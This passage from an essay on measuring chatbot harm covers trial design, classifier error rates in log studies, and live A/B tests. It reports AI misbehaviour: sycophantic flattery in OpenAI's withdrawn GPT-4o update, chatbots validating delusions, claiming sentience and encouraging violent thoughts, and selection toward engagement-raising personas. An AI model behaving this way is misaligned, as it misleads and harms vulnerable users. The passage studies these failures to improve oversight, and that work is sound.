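The choice of bound is then critical. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for choosing one use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. That may suit a psychology laboratory, but in a safety study it would reward a company for running a small trial, because a smaller trial would have a more lenient bound.

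Medicine often sets the bound at the smallest change that a patient notices. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale. This doesn't suit diffuse harm either, since a shift that nobody notices can still harm many people. Bounds from other fields don't carry over. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) used a bound of 0.20 SD when comparing a chatbot with a single written message. If a company used that bound for loneliness, a shift just inside it that affected everyone equally could put 1.3 million more people per 100 million beyond the danger point.

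It is better to start from the number of people harmed. If a company decides that 100,000 additional people in serious difficulty per 100 million users would be unacceptable, a uniform shift of about 0.018 SD is too much. Ruling out a harm of that size takes about 38,000 people per group.

### When everything is significant

Large platforms have the opposite problem. With a million users in each group, a study can detect an effect of 0.004 SD. If WHO-5 scores have an SD of 20 points, that effect is 0.08 of a point, about how much the average would fall if one user in 50 marked one answer one step lower. A headline about a "significant decline in well-being" would be accurate but would badly mislead readers about the size of the decline.

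However, a difference that is small in SDs can still matter. The rise in crises from 0.15% to 0.18% is also tiny, at 0.007 SD, but it means 30,000 more people in crisis. Researchers should report how many people a difference affects and how badly, and use the word "significant" only in the technical appendix.

Larger samples also don't correct systematic errors. If a logging fault drops some late-night sessions from only one group, a study of a million users will still produce a very narrow confidence interval around the wrong estimate.

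### Several outcomes and subgroups

The company can test its primary outcome at the usual 5% significance level. For the two secondary outcomes, it can use Holm's method, a common safeguard against false alarms that *Deflecting the Value Compass* also uses. A *p-value* is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the measured one. Under Holm's method, the smaller of the two p-values must be below 0.025. If it is, researchers compare the larger one with 0.05. P-values of 0.03 and 0.04 would each look significant alone, but neither passes under Holm's method because the smaller one is above 0.025.

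To keep 80% power at the strictest significance threshold, a study needs 21% more people if it tests two outcomes instead of one, and 90% more if it tests twenty.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks for p-values below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, though it allows looser thresholds for preregistered studies with over 1,000 people per group. A strict threshold makes sense for claims that a product works, but it favours the company when the claim is that the product does harm. A study planned to have an 80% chance of detecting a harm of a given size at the usual threshold of 0.05 has only a 50% chance at 0.005. A company should report the estimate and its confidence interval whether or not the result meets the threshold.

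The guidelines call for testing whether the effect *differs* between subgroups. A significant effect among lonely users and a nonsignificant one among the rest doesn't show a difference, since the second result may have only just missed significance. If half the users were lonely at the start, each half gives an estimate with twice the variance of the overall one, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. The test therefore needs about four times as many people, so detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between the two halves takes 6,280 people per group, compared with 1,570 for an overall effect of the same size.

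A team that searches 40 subgroups for harm should expect about two false alarms even if the chatbot is harmless. The team can still search, but it should test any finding on new users before treating it as established.

### People who drop out

Some participants will not answer the final survey. If 20% are likely to drop out, a study that needs 1,570 people per group should start with about 1,960. The extra recruits make up for the smaller sample, but they do not correct the bias that results if the people who leave differ from those who stay.

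Suppose a new version makes 50 more people in every 1,000 lonely. With the old version, 10% of users skip the final survey, whether or not they are lonely. With the new version, 30% of lonely users and 10% of the others skip it.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lonely after 12 weeks | 200 (20%) | 250 (25%) |
| People who answer the survey | 900 | 850 |
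| Lonely among those who answer | 180 (20%) | 175 (20.6%) |

A harm of five percentage points is now almost undetectable in the results. The only clue is that 15% of people are missing from one group and 10% from the other, a gap that chance would rarely produce in groups this large. The guidelines advise researchers to monitor such gaps because the gaps themselves may be a sign of harm.

They also recommend analysing everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, even people who hardly used the chatbot. Otherwise users who quit because it upset them would drop out of the comparison. The company should therefore keep surveying people after they stop using the product. Including everyone dilutes the measured effect. If only half the group ever encounters the new feature, the average effect halves and the study needs four times as many people.

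Some users still won't answer, but researchers can calculate the highest and lowest effects their answers could produce. If every missing user of the new version is lonely and no missing user of the old one is, the new version raises the share of lonely users by 14.5 percentage points. In the opposite case, it lowers the share by 10.5 points. Recruiting more users does not narrow this range, but getting answers from half of the missing users would halve it.

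## Reading conversation logs at scale

A company that stores its users' conversations can search them for signs of harm without recruiting participants, and it can search enough of them to find events that occur in only one chat in a thousand. No team could read that many. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, OpenAI has too few staff to keep up with reviewing disturbing ChatGPT messages. Companies therefore rely on *classifiers*, programs that label conversations automatically and are now often language models.

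A typical study has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of conversations from a fixed period.
2. Define each sign of interest, with examples of what counts and what doesn't, and have the classifier label every conversation.
3. Have people label some of the same conversations independently, and compare their labels with the classifier's.
4. Group similar conversations to learn what lies behind the labels.
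5. Report only totals and general descriptions, so that nobody can recognise a user.

### How Clio keeps staff out of the chats

Anthropic built a tool called Clio for this kind of analysis (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). A language model first summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as its topic. Clio then turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and a standard algorithm groups the summaries whose numbers are close. A model then writes a title and description for each group and arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

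Analysts see the groups rather than the individual chats. The model is instructed to omit private details from both the summaries and the group descriptions. Clio also discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any remaining description that contains private information. In a check on 5,000 conversations, no private information survived all four safeguards. This result doesn't mathematically guarantee privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) investigates how someone could extract private information from such summaries.

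When enforcing its rules, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final check so that a small number of authorised staff can trace results to accounts and read flagged chats.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that it can sort conversations by topic, but recognising emotional dependence is harder than identifying a topic. Clio's minimum group size also hides rare events, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that it cannot be used to prove a pattern is absent. It is most useful for finding common patterns that nobody thought to look for.

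### OpenAI's study of heavy voice users

Until late 2024, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) report the company's first attempt in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They wrote 25 classifiers, five for broad themes such as loneliness and dependence, and twenty for narrower signs such as the chatbot calling the user "honey" or the user being upset that it was unavailable. A narrow classifier ran only if a related broad one had flagged the conversation. The team made about 36 million classifications of over 3 million conversations, and no person read the chats.

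The study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk with ChatGPT aloud. The researchers added anyone who was among its 1,000 heaviest users on any day to a group of "power users" and followed their conversations from then on. They compared this group with a random sample of voice users.

Power users triggered every classifier more often, and some more than twice as often. The differences among power users were even larger, and an average across all users would have hidden them. Among about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English, the typical user triggered most classifiers in fewer than 1% of conversations or never, while a small number triggered them in over half.

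The company also showed users a pop-up survey of 11 questions and received 4,076 responses. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to say they would be upset if its voice or personality changed, but only a minority in either group called it a friend. For about 400 people, the researchers could compare survey answers with conversations. Those who called ChatGPT a friend also expressed affection and sought support in more of their chats. This is useful evidence that the classifiers detect something real, though the respondents were people who chose to answer a pop-up.

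Phang and colleagues fitted a straight line to each power user's daily share of flagged conversations to see whether emotional use grew. Most lines were flat or falling, and a small group's rose. The falling lines are only partly reassuring, because some decline was likely anyway. People joined the group on a day of exceptionally heavy use, when their emotional use may also have been near its peak. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something in the users' lives caused the increases.

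### OpenAI's weekly rates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a post from October of that year, gave estimates for the whole service.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, plans or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

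The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Some people appear in more than one row.

ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. Many of those with suicidal thoughts would have had them without ChatGPT. The post also states that an update cut undesirable replies in these areas by 65% to 80%, but this measures what the chatbot wrote, not how users fared.

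OpenAI warned that the estimates could change significantly as its methods improved, and that small differences in measurement have a large effect when events are this rare. The post gives no error rates for the classifiers behind the table, so the percentages are hard to interpret.

### When most flags are wrong

Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 shows real emotional dependence. A classifier catches 90% of these conversations (its *sensitivity*) and wrongly flags 0.5% of all the others (its *false-positive rate*). Both figures sound excellent. Here is what happens with 100,000 conversations:

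| | Real cases | Other conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 500 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 99,400 | 99,410 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 590 flags are right, or about 15%. A company that reported the flagged rate of 0.59% would overstate the problem almost sixfold. If it knows the classifier's error rates, it can correct the estimate:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

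In this example, that is (0.0059 − 0.005) / (0.9 − 0.005), or about 0.001, which is the right answer.

However, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the false-positive rate. If the rate is 0.4% but the company believes it is 0.5%, the formula gives a negative number of dependent conversations. To estimate the rate to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to label about 76,000 harmless conversations.

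Having people check a random sample of the flagged conversations is much cheaper. If they find that 15% of 500 flags are correct, the company can multiply the flagged rate by 0.15 and divide by the sensitivity, which again gives about 0.1%. If the sensitivity is known, the 95% interval is roughly 0.08% to 0.12%. But sensitivity is difficult to measure in a random sample, because only one unflagged conversation in 10,000 is a missed case.

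Human labels are also imperfect. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT's replies in such conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

False positives can also distort a comparison between two versions of a chatbot. If real cases of dependence double from 0.1% to 0.2%, the flagged rate rises only from 0.59% to 0.68%. But if the new version's warmer tone raises the classifier's false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.6%, the flagged rate reaches 0.69% without any change in dependence. A company should therefore check the labels separately for each version.

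### Conversations, users and weeks

The same rate per conversation can correspond to very different numbers of affected people. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of Claude conversations. If every user had ten conversations a week, that rate could mean that 0.76% of users had one such conversation each, or that 0.076% of users had ten. A company has to link conversations by account to find out which is closer to the truth.

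The period over which users are counted matters too. If a different 0.15% of users showed signs of emotional attachment each week, almost 8% would show them within a year. If the same people showed them every week, the yearly figure would still be 0.15%, but their attachment would be far more persistent. OpenAI's weekly figures are consistent with either case.

Counting users with at least one flagged conversation also makes heavy users look worse than they are. If the false-positive rate is 0.5% and errors are independent, a person who has two harmless conversations in a week has a 1% chance of at least one false flag, while a person who has 100 has a 39% chance. Phang and colleagues avoided this by calculating the share of each user's conversations that a classifier flagged.

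Long conversations raise the same difficulty when a single flagged message is enough to flag the whole chat. Phang and colleagues propose scoring a conversation by the chance that a random handful of its messages would include a flagged one. For a conversation with N messages, of which m are flagged, and a handful of K, the score is

1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. A conversation of 100 messages with one flag scores 0.1 if the handful is ten, instead of counting as a full case. When they applied this to chats from the trial that ran alongside the log study, the heaviest users' scores fell relative to everyone else's, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

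### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues looked for three ways a conversation might disempower someone: distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their own value judgements, or taking over decisions that should reflect their values. A small model first screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as routine programming, leaving 110,233 of the 1.5 million. For each of these, a larger model rated the risk of each kind of disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four circumstances that might increase the risk, including emotional attachment to the chatbot and dependence on it. Clio then grouped descriptions of the conversations.

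Each of the three kinds of distortion was rated severe in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. In about one in 300 conversations, the user appeared severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. A service's overall rate therefore depends heavily on how many programmers use it.

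The groups suggest that in conversations that distorted beliefs, users often asked Claude to confirm a suspicion or a grand idea, Claude did so emphatically, and the users built further on its answer. Claude rarely invented a falsehood. Most of these conversations escalated, while conversations in which users asked for moral verdicts, often about a partner, tended to stay at the same level.

The evidence for the exact rates is weaker. To check the classifier, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. The model's rating matched exactly 74% of the time and was at most one level off 96% of the time, but one level is the difference between moderate and severe. The 0.076% figure represents about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that passed the screen, so if the model wrongly rated 1% of the screened conversations as severe, errors alone could explain all of it. A sample of 50 conversations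 is too small to rule that out, since even if the check had found no errors, a false-positive rate of 6% would still be plausible.

The screen also caused errors in the other direction. In a test on 5,000 conversations, it removed 12% of those that the larger model rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating the rates as precise. The difference between topics is more reliable because it is so large, although a classifier may make more mistakes in emotional conversations than in technical ones.

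In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some said they had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users typically reported sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a likely lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. That is plausible, but the team had only a handful of real examples to check the classifiers against, so false positives could also have inflated the figures.

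### What user feedback leaves out

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied trends in over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of these conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the share kept rising for several months, whereas a new model's direct effect should appear immediately.

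A change in topics does not fully explain the rise, because it also occurred within the riskiest topics. But people who rate conversations are not typical users, and their reasons for rating can change. Suppose 1,000 users each rate one conversation in a month, and 600 of the conversations are complaints about failed tasks while 50 are potentially disempowering, a rate of 5%. A better model then halves the complaints to 300. If there are still 50 potentially disempowering conversations, they now make up 7% of the 700 rated, so the problem appears to have grown even though their number is the same. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude.

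Users who had apparently adopted a false belief gave a thumbs-up more often than average, while those who had acted against their own values did so far less often. People are unlikely to complain about a false belief while they still hold it, though they can complain about a message they regret sending. A company that waits for bad ratings will therefore miss some of the most serious cases. The ratings do not show that users would have preferred a flattering reply to a more honest one, because users rated whole conversations and never saw the alternative.

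### Chats from people who had delusions

Another approach starts with people who say a chatbot harmed them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 such users. Some responded to a public call and uploaded their own chats, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. Journalists had already reported on several of the cases.

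The researchers read samples of the chats, drew up 28 labels with a psychiatrist's help, and had a language model apply them to every message. They then labelled 560 messages themselves. Agreement between the model and the researchers was 0.57, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers agreed with one another about equally well, at 0.61, so much of the disagreement is probably because these messages are hard to judge.

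Over 80% of the chatbots' messages contained flattery or excessive agreement, and 21% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Conversations tended to continue much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship.

A sample of chats selected because they involved harm can show that such replies occur in real conversations and what comes before them. For a chatbot that encourages violence, that evidence is enough to justify action. The sample can also help measure a classifier's sensitivity, because it supplies known cases that are almost impossible to find at random. A company could run its own classifier on these chats and count how many it misses. The result would apply only to severe cases that someone noticed, and the classifier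 might do worse on milder ones.

Such a sample can't show how common delusions are among users, because Moore and colleagues included only chats with signs of delusion, so every participant showed them. Dupré (2026) reports 4,761 conversations in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, but they come from 19 people, which is too few to study how people differ.

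The sample also cannot show that flattery caused the delusions, because chatbots may flatter other heavy users just as much. Researchers could test this by comparing harmed users with unharmed users of similar age and use, as epidemiologists do in a *case-control study*. They should count only the replies that came before the first sign of delusion, since a user with grand ideas may prompt more flattery. Moore told Dupré that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" these spirals. The chats clearly support the claim that chatbots encouraged delusional ideas, but they do not show whether the delusions would have developed anyway.

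### Outside the chat

Logs omit whatever users don't type. Someone who has stopped seeing friends may talk to a chatbot only about work, and someone who is ashamed of their spending may never mention it. If a user stops using the chatbot, the log looks the same whether they have recovered, switched to another chatbot or gone into hospital.

Some signs of harm may be visible only across many conversations. OpenAI notes, in describing a later safety feature, that signals of risk can be spread over several messages and become clear only over time. Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation separately, so a person who asked for reassurance in thirty short chats in one night could have looked like thirty people with an ordinary worry. Phang and colleagues solved this by linking chats by account, but doing so creates a more revealing record of each person. A survey can capture some of what happens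 outside the chat for those who answer it.

Linking cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot, or with a different version of it. In OpenAI's logs, most classifiers flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations, apparently because people who wanted an emotional conversation chose voice. When the accompanying trial assigned people to voice or text at random, the researchers found no clear sign that voice made people more emotional. The same doubt applies to the rise in Claude's figures around June 2025, and a holdout group could have settled it.

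## Running a randomized test on the live platform

A company can answer such questions because it decides which version of a model each user receives. To run an A/B test, its software typically combines each account's ID with the name of the test and converts the result into an effectively random number from 0 to 99. Accounts numbered 0 to 49 might keep the old version while the rest get the new one. An account's number stays the same throughout the test, so each user gets the same version on every visit. The next test has a different name, which gives accounts new numbers and divides users differently.

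Assigning each account to a single version matters when a harm develops slowly. If the company chose a version at random for each conversation, nearly everyone would soon have used both, and nobody could tell which one had affected them. A side-by-side test, in which a user sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one, has the same weakness.

Before looking at outcomes, analysts check that the groups are about the expected size and that they used the product similarly before the test. An unexpected difference in size often means that a fault has dropped some users from one group. Analysts then compare the average outcome in the two groups. They should calculate the uncertainty from the number of users, not the number of messages, because many messages from one person are still evidence about only that person.

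### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it updated GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. The new version did better in the test, but OpenAI withdrew it within days of its release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that this version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

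The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as an additional score in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of the main training score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The New York Times reported that engineers had made many candidate versions and put a handful with the best results on intelligence and safety tests into the A/B test. A small number of users tried them while OpenAI recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Four employees told the newspaper that users preferred the replies from one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back daily when they used it.

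All of these measures favor a chatbot that pleases people, and flattery pleases many of them. The thumbs ratings were an especially poor check because OpenAI had also used such ratings to train the model, so it should score well on them whether or not it had become more helpful.

Staff also tried the model by hand, which the company calls a "vibe check", and some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But The New York Times reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, managers gave the good numbers more weight than the testers' unease. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy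 among its release checks, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about absurd flattery. Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

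OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its A/B tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even when the A/B results look good. This is probably the most useful promise, because the next unexpected problem will also lack a metric at first. OpenAI did not say which outcomes its improved A/B tests would measure.

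Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and The New York Times counts among them GG, the version that OpenAI restored. An ordinary A/B test can't reveal this kind of drift because it compares each new version only with the current one. If the current version already flatters people too much, a new version that flatters them just as much will pass.

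### What OpenAI has measured since

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares more about whether people get what they came for than about how long they spend. It also said that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and that it was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. Return rates still mattered commercially. According to The New York Times, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

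OpenAI started to look for bad behaviour within its A/B tests. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies in early test traffic had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. In October, it added *emotional reliance*, its term for unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT, to the standard tests for future models. In those tests, a language model grades replies for content that would encourage emotional reliance.

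OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) measures emotional reliance in both prepared conversations and live A/B tests. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) use simulated users who respond to what the model writes instead of prepared conversations. The table compares each model with its predecessor.

| Model | Emotional reliance in prepared or simulated conversations | Emotional reliance in live A/B tests |
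|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant (November 2025) | Slightly worse | Possibly worse, with low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking (November 2025) | Slightly worse | Better, with high confidence |
| GPT-5.3 Instant (March 2026) | Better: 99.2% of replies acceptable, up from 95.2% | No result given |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) | No significant change | No increase in undesirable replies observed |

The two methods disagreed about GPT-5.1 Thinking. They can disagree because the prepared conversations were close to a worst case, often very long and already containing bad replies from older models, whereas the A/B tests covered ordinary use. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant although both methods hinted at a decline, and said it would investigate further. It noted that the model still did better than the August version of GPT-5.

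The live results are reassuring only if the tests were large enough, and OpenAI warned of wide error bars. If 0.15% of users show signs of emotional attachment in a week, a test with 50,000 users per group would have 75 such people in each. That number would have to rise by about half in one group for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The finding for GPT-5.5 Instant came without a sample size or a confidence interval, so readers can't tell how large an increase it rules out.

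OpenAI has continued this work with newer models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than its predecessor on a test of emotional reliance for users under 18. But all of these tests grade what the chatbot writes rather than measure how users fare.

### A warm persona on Agnes AI

*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized comparison of two chatbot personas on Agnes AI, a chatbot platform based in Singapore. The researchers came from several universities and the company behind the platform. They studied 9,586 newly registered users in December 2025. The platform randomly gave 4,865 of them a persona designed to be warm, empathetic and engaging, and 4,721 a neutral, concise, task-focused one. Both personas ran on the same underlying model with different system prompts, and each user kept the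 same persona for 18 days. A difference in group size at least this large would occur by chance in about one in seven such trials, and the groups' earlier use was similar.

| Outcome over 18 days | Effect of the warm persona |
|---|---|
| Chat rounds (a user's message and the replies to it) | +24.2% |
| Sessions | +8.1% |
| Total time in sessions | +10.6% |
| Files created, such as images and reports | +12.3% |

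The main analysis understates the uncertainty in the figure for chat rounds because its formula assumes fairly even use. A few people used the chatbot far more than the rest, and the average was 11 rounds with a standard deviation of 41. An alternative analysis in the appendix, which accounts for this spread, estimates an increase of 2.3 rounds per user, with a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 4.0 rounds, or roughly 7% to 41%.

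The most striking result is a 49.4% increase in later sessions that began with socializing, such as small talk, companionship or role-play. The count covers everyone in the experiment, not just people who had originally come to socialize. The share of users with any such session rose by only 1.2 percentage points, from roughly 6% to 7%, or about 60 extra people in the warm group. Much of the increase therefore came from a small minority who returned repeatedly. The 49.4% estimate relies on the same kind of formula, so it is probably also less precise than it looks.

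The researchers measured no well-being outcomes, such as loneliness, dependence, sleep or time with friends. Even the number of files people created does not show that they got what they wanted. The amount of chat also reveals little about how people were affected. In the first session, the warm persona increased chat rounds by about 16% both for people who opened with socializing and for those who opened by seeking information, but only the information seekers also created more files. The extra socializing may have comforted people, taken time from their friends, or done neither.

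The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot's manner alone can make people talk to it more. A company that chooses versions by how much people use them will therefore tend to end up with warmer ones, even if nobody intends to encourage dependence. We do not know whether the warm persona harmed anyone. Participants averaged only 1.7 sessions in 18 days, which is little time to become attached, and as new users they had no existing relationship with the chatbot to deepen. The persona also combined several traits, so the results cannot separate the effect of empathy from the effect of, say, asking more questions.

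### Surveying both groups

A short survey of a random sample from each group would have made the experiment much more informative about harm. The company with the warmer chatbot can use such a survey to measure the outcomes it has already chosen: loneliness, emotional dependence and hours with other people.

At the start of the test, the survey should draw names at random from everyone assigned to each version. A pop-up in the app is cheaper but reaches only people who still use the product, and the new version may change who those people are. For example, the new version might have no effect on loneliness, but lonely people might be more likely to keep using it.

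| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Users assigned | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Lonely after 12 weeks | 2,000 (20%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Still active, so they see the pop-up | 3,000 | 3,300 |
| Lonely among those still active | 600 (20%) | 900 (27%) |

Even if everyone who saw the pop-up answered it, the company would conclude that a harmless version had made people lonelier. If the new version instead drove lonely people away, the same survey could hide a real harm. Email invitations avoid this problem because they also reach people who have left.

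Many people will ignore the email, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. The company can pick a random quarter of the non-responders, offer them more money and contact them repeatedly, then count each answer from this group four times. If most of them reply, the final estimate will represent nearly everyone, and it will cost much less than pursuing every non-responder. Both arms of the experiment must receive the same invitations, reminders and payments.

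Questions about dependence may also make people reconsider how they use the chatbot. To check, the company can compare the usage of people who received an invitation with that of similar people who didn't.

### Keeping some users on the old version

Most A/B tests end within weeks, and then everyone gets the winning version. To continue the comparison, the company might keep a holdout group of 1% of users on the old version for six months or a year while everyone else gets the new version and later updates.

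A holdout group is the best defence against the drift that made GG look acceptable. Suppose a company releases six updates, each of which raises emotional dependence by 0.02 SD, and surveys 5,000 people per group in every A/B test. The standard error is also 0.02 SD, so all six tests could easily fail to detect an effect. After the sixth update, a survey of 5,000 people in the holdout group and 5,000 other users would show a gap of 0.12 SD, six times the standard error.

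The holdout group shows the combined effect of everything that changed, so it can reveal a problem without identifying which update caused it. The company then has to test the most likely causes separately. It also has to pay to keep an old model running, and users in the group miss out on improvements. They should still get urgent safety fixes, even though the comparison will then no longer measure the effects of those fixes. If users can choose their own model, some will switch away from the old one, and the company should still count them in their original group.

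### Deciding in advance when to stop

OpenAI's managers had to weigh their testers' unease against favourable data just before a release, and they had no rule for doing so. A preregistered plan can include such a rule.

The rules should account for repeated checks. If a company surveys different people after 3, 6, 9 and 12 weeks and applies the usual 5% threshold each time, the risk of a false alarm rises to about 19%, as it does with four unrelated outcomes. Requiring a p-value below 0.0125 at each check keeps the overall risk at or below 5%. The company might reasonably accept a higher risk of false alarms, because an unnecessary delay is usually less serious than a harm that reaches millions of people.

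| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| Dependence is higher on the new version, with p below 0.0125 at any check | Stop adding users and prepare to withdraw the version |
| Experienced testers object to something that no metric covers | Delay the release until the team has found a way to test it |
| The chatbot encourages someone to harm themselves | Investigate at once, without waiting for statistics |
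| After 12 weeks, the data rule out any harm larger than the agreed limit | Release, but keep the holdout group |

If people have become attached to a version, withdrawing it overnight could cause the distress that the company is trying to prevent. When there is no immediate danger, it may be better to explain the change and make it gradually.

### Heavy and vulnerable users

The company should also examine heavy users and vulnerable users separately, and it has to define both groups using information from before the test. Heavy users could be the top 5% by active days in the month before the test, and vulnerable users could be the loneliest fifth on the starting survey.

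Defining heavy users by what they do *during* the test would bias a comparison of heavy users on the two versions. If a warmer chatbot turns lonely people from light users into heavy ones, the heavy users on the new version will be lonelier than those on the old version, even if nobody's loneliness has changed. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because it makes only the full groups comparable. The company can still test whether the new version creates more heavy users, because that comparison includes everyone.

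New users have no history, so Li and colleagues sorted them by their first message, written before the persona could influence them. Human reviewers who didn't know which persona each user had also checked 1,600 of the automatic labels. They found an error rate of about 16% for both personas, so mislabelling is unlikely to have favoured either one.

### Effects that fade or grow

People often use a new feature more at first because they are curious, which researchers call a *novelty effect*. Some users instead use it less at first because they dislike any change until they get used to it. A two-week test can therefore overstate a lasting effect or miss one.

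Plotting the difference between the groups week by week helps separate a passing reaction from a lasting effect. On Agnes AI, the warm persona increased sessions by 3% in the first six days, 25% in the next six and 30% in the last six. Its effect on total time shrank from 9% to 3% over the same period. The growing effect on sessions does not look like a novelty effect, but the later estimates are uncertain. They are also percentages of a much smaller amount of use, because many newcomers had left by then.

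For existing users, the company can stagger the start by giving one random group the new version immediately and another group eight weeks later. At week 12, the first group has used it for 12 weeks and the second for four. If the first group is more dependent, longer exposure is the likely reason, because both groups have the same version and are answering in the same week.

### When one user's version affects another

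A simple A/B test assumes that there is no *interference*, meaning that each person's outcome depends only on their own version. But if a warmer chatbot leads someone to spend fewer evenings with friends, the friends may become lonelier too, including those who still have the old version.

Suppose the new version raises a user's loneliness by 0.06 SD, and having friends who all use it raises a person's loneliness by 0.02 SD, whether or not that person uses it too. In a test that gives the new version to half of all users, about half of everyone's friends have it. Loneliness then rises by 0.07 SD in the new group and 0.01 SD in the old one. The difference between the groups is 0.06 SD, but releasing the version to everyone would raise loneliness by 0.08 SD.

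Assigning whole communities to one version keeps most friends in the same group. The company could use cities, schools or shared family accounts. This takes more people because neighbours resemble one another. If the company surveys m people in each community, and the correlation between members of the same community is r, the required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

With 1,000 people per city and a correlation of only 0.01, the company needs 11 times as many people. With three people per family account and a correlation of 0.2, it needs 1.4 times as many. Testing by family therefore requires far fewer people, but most friendships are with people outside the home. City-wide tests also need many cities, since a local flood or exam season could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the chatbot.

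A more informative design varies the share of users who receive the new version. The company might give it to 10% of users in some randomly chosen cities and 90% in others. If people who still have the old version are lonelier in the 90% cities, the new version is affecting people who don't use it. This spillover may be smaller for chatbots than for social networks, where users contact one another through the product. But loneliness depends on other people, so a company shouldn't assume the spillover is zero.

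### Predicting effects a year ahead

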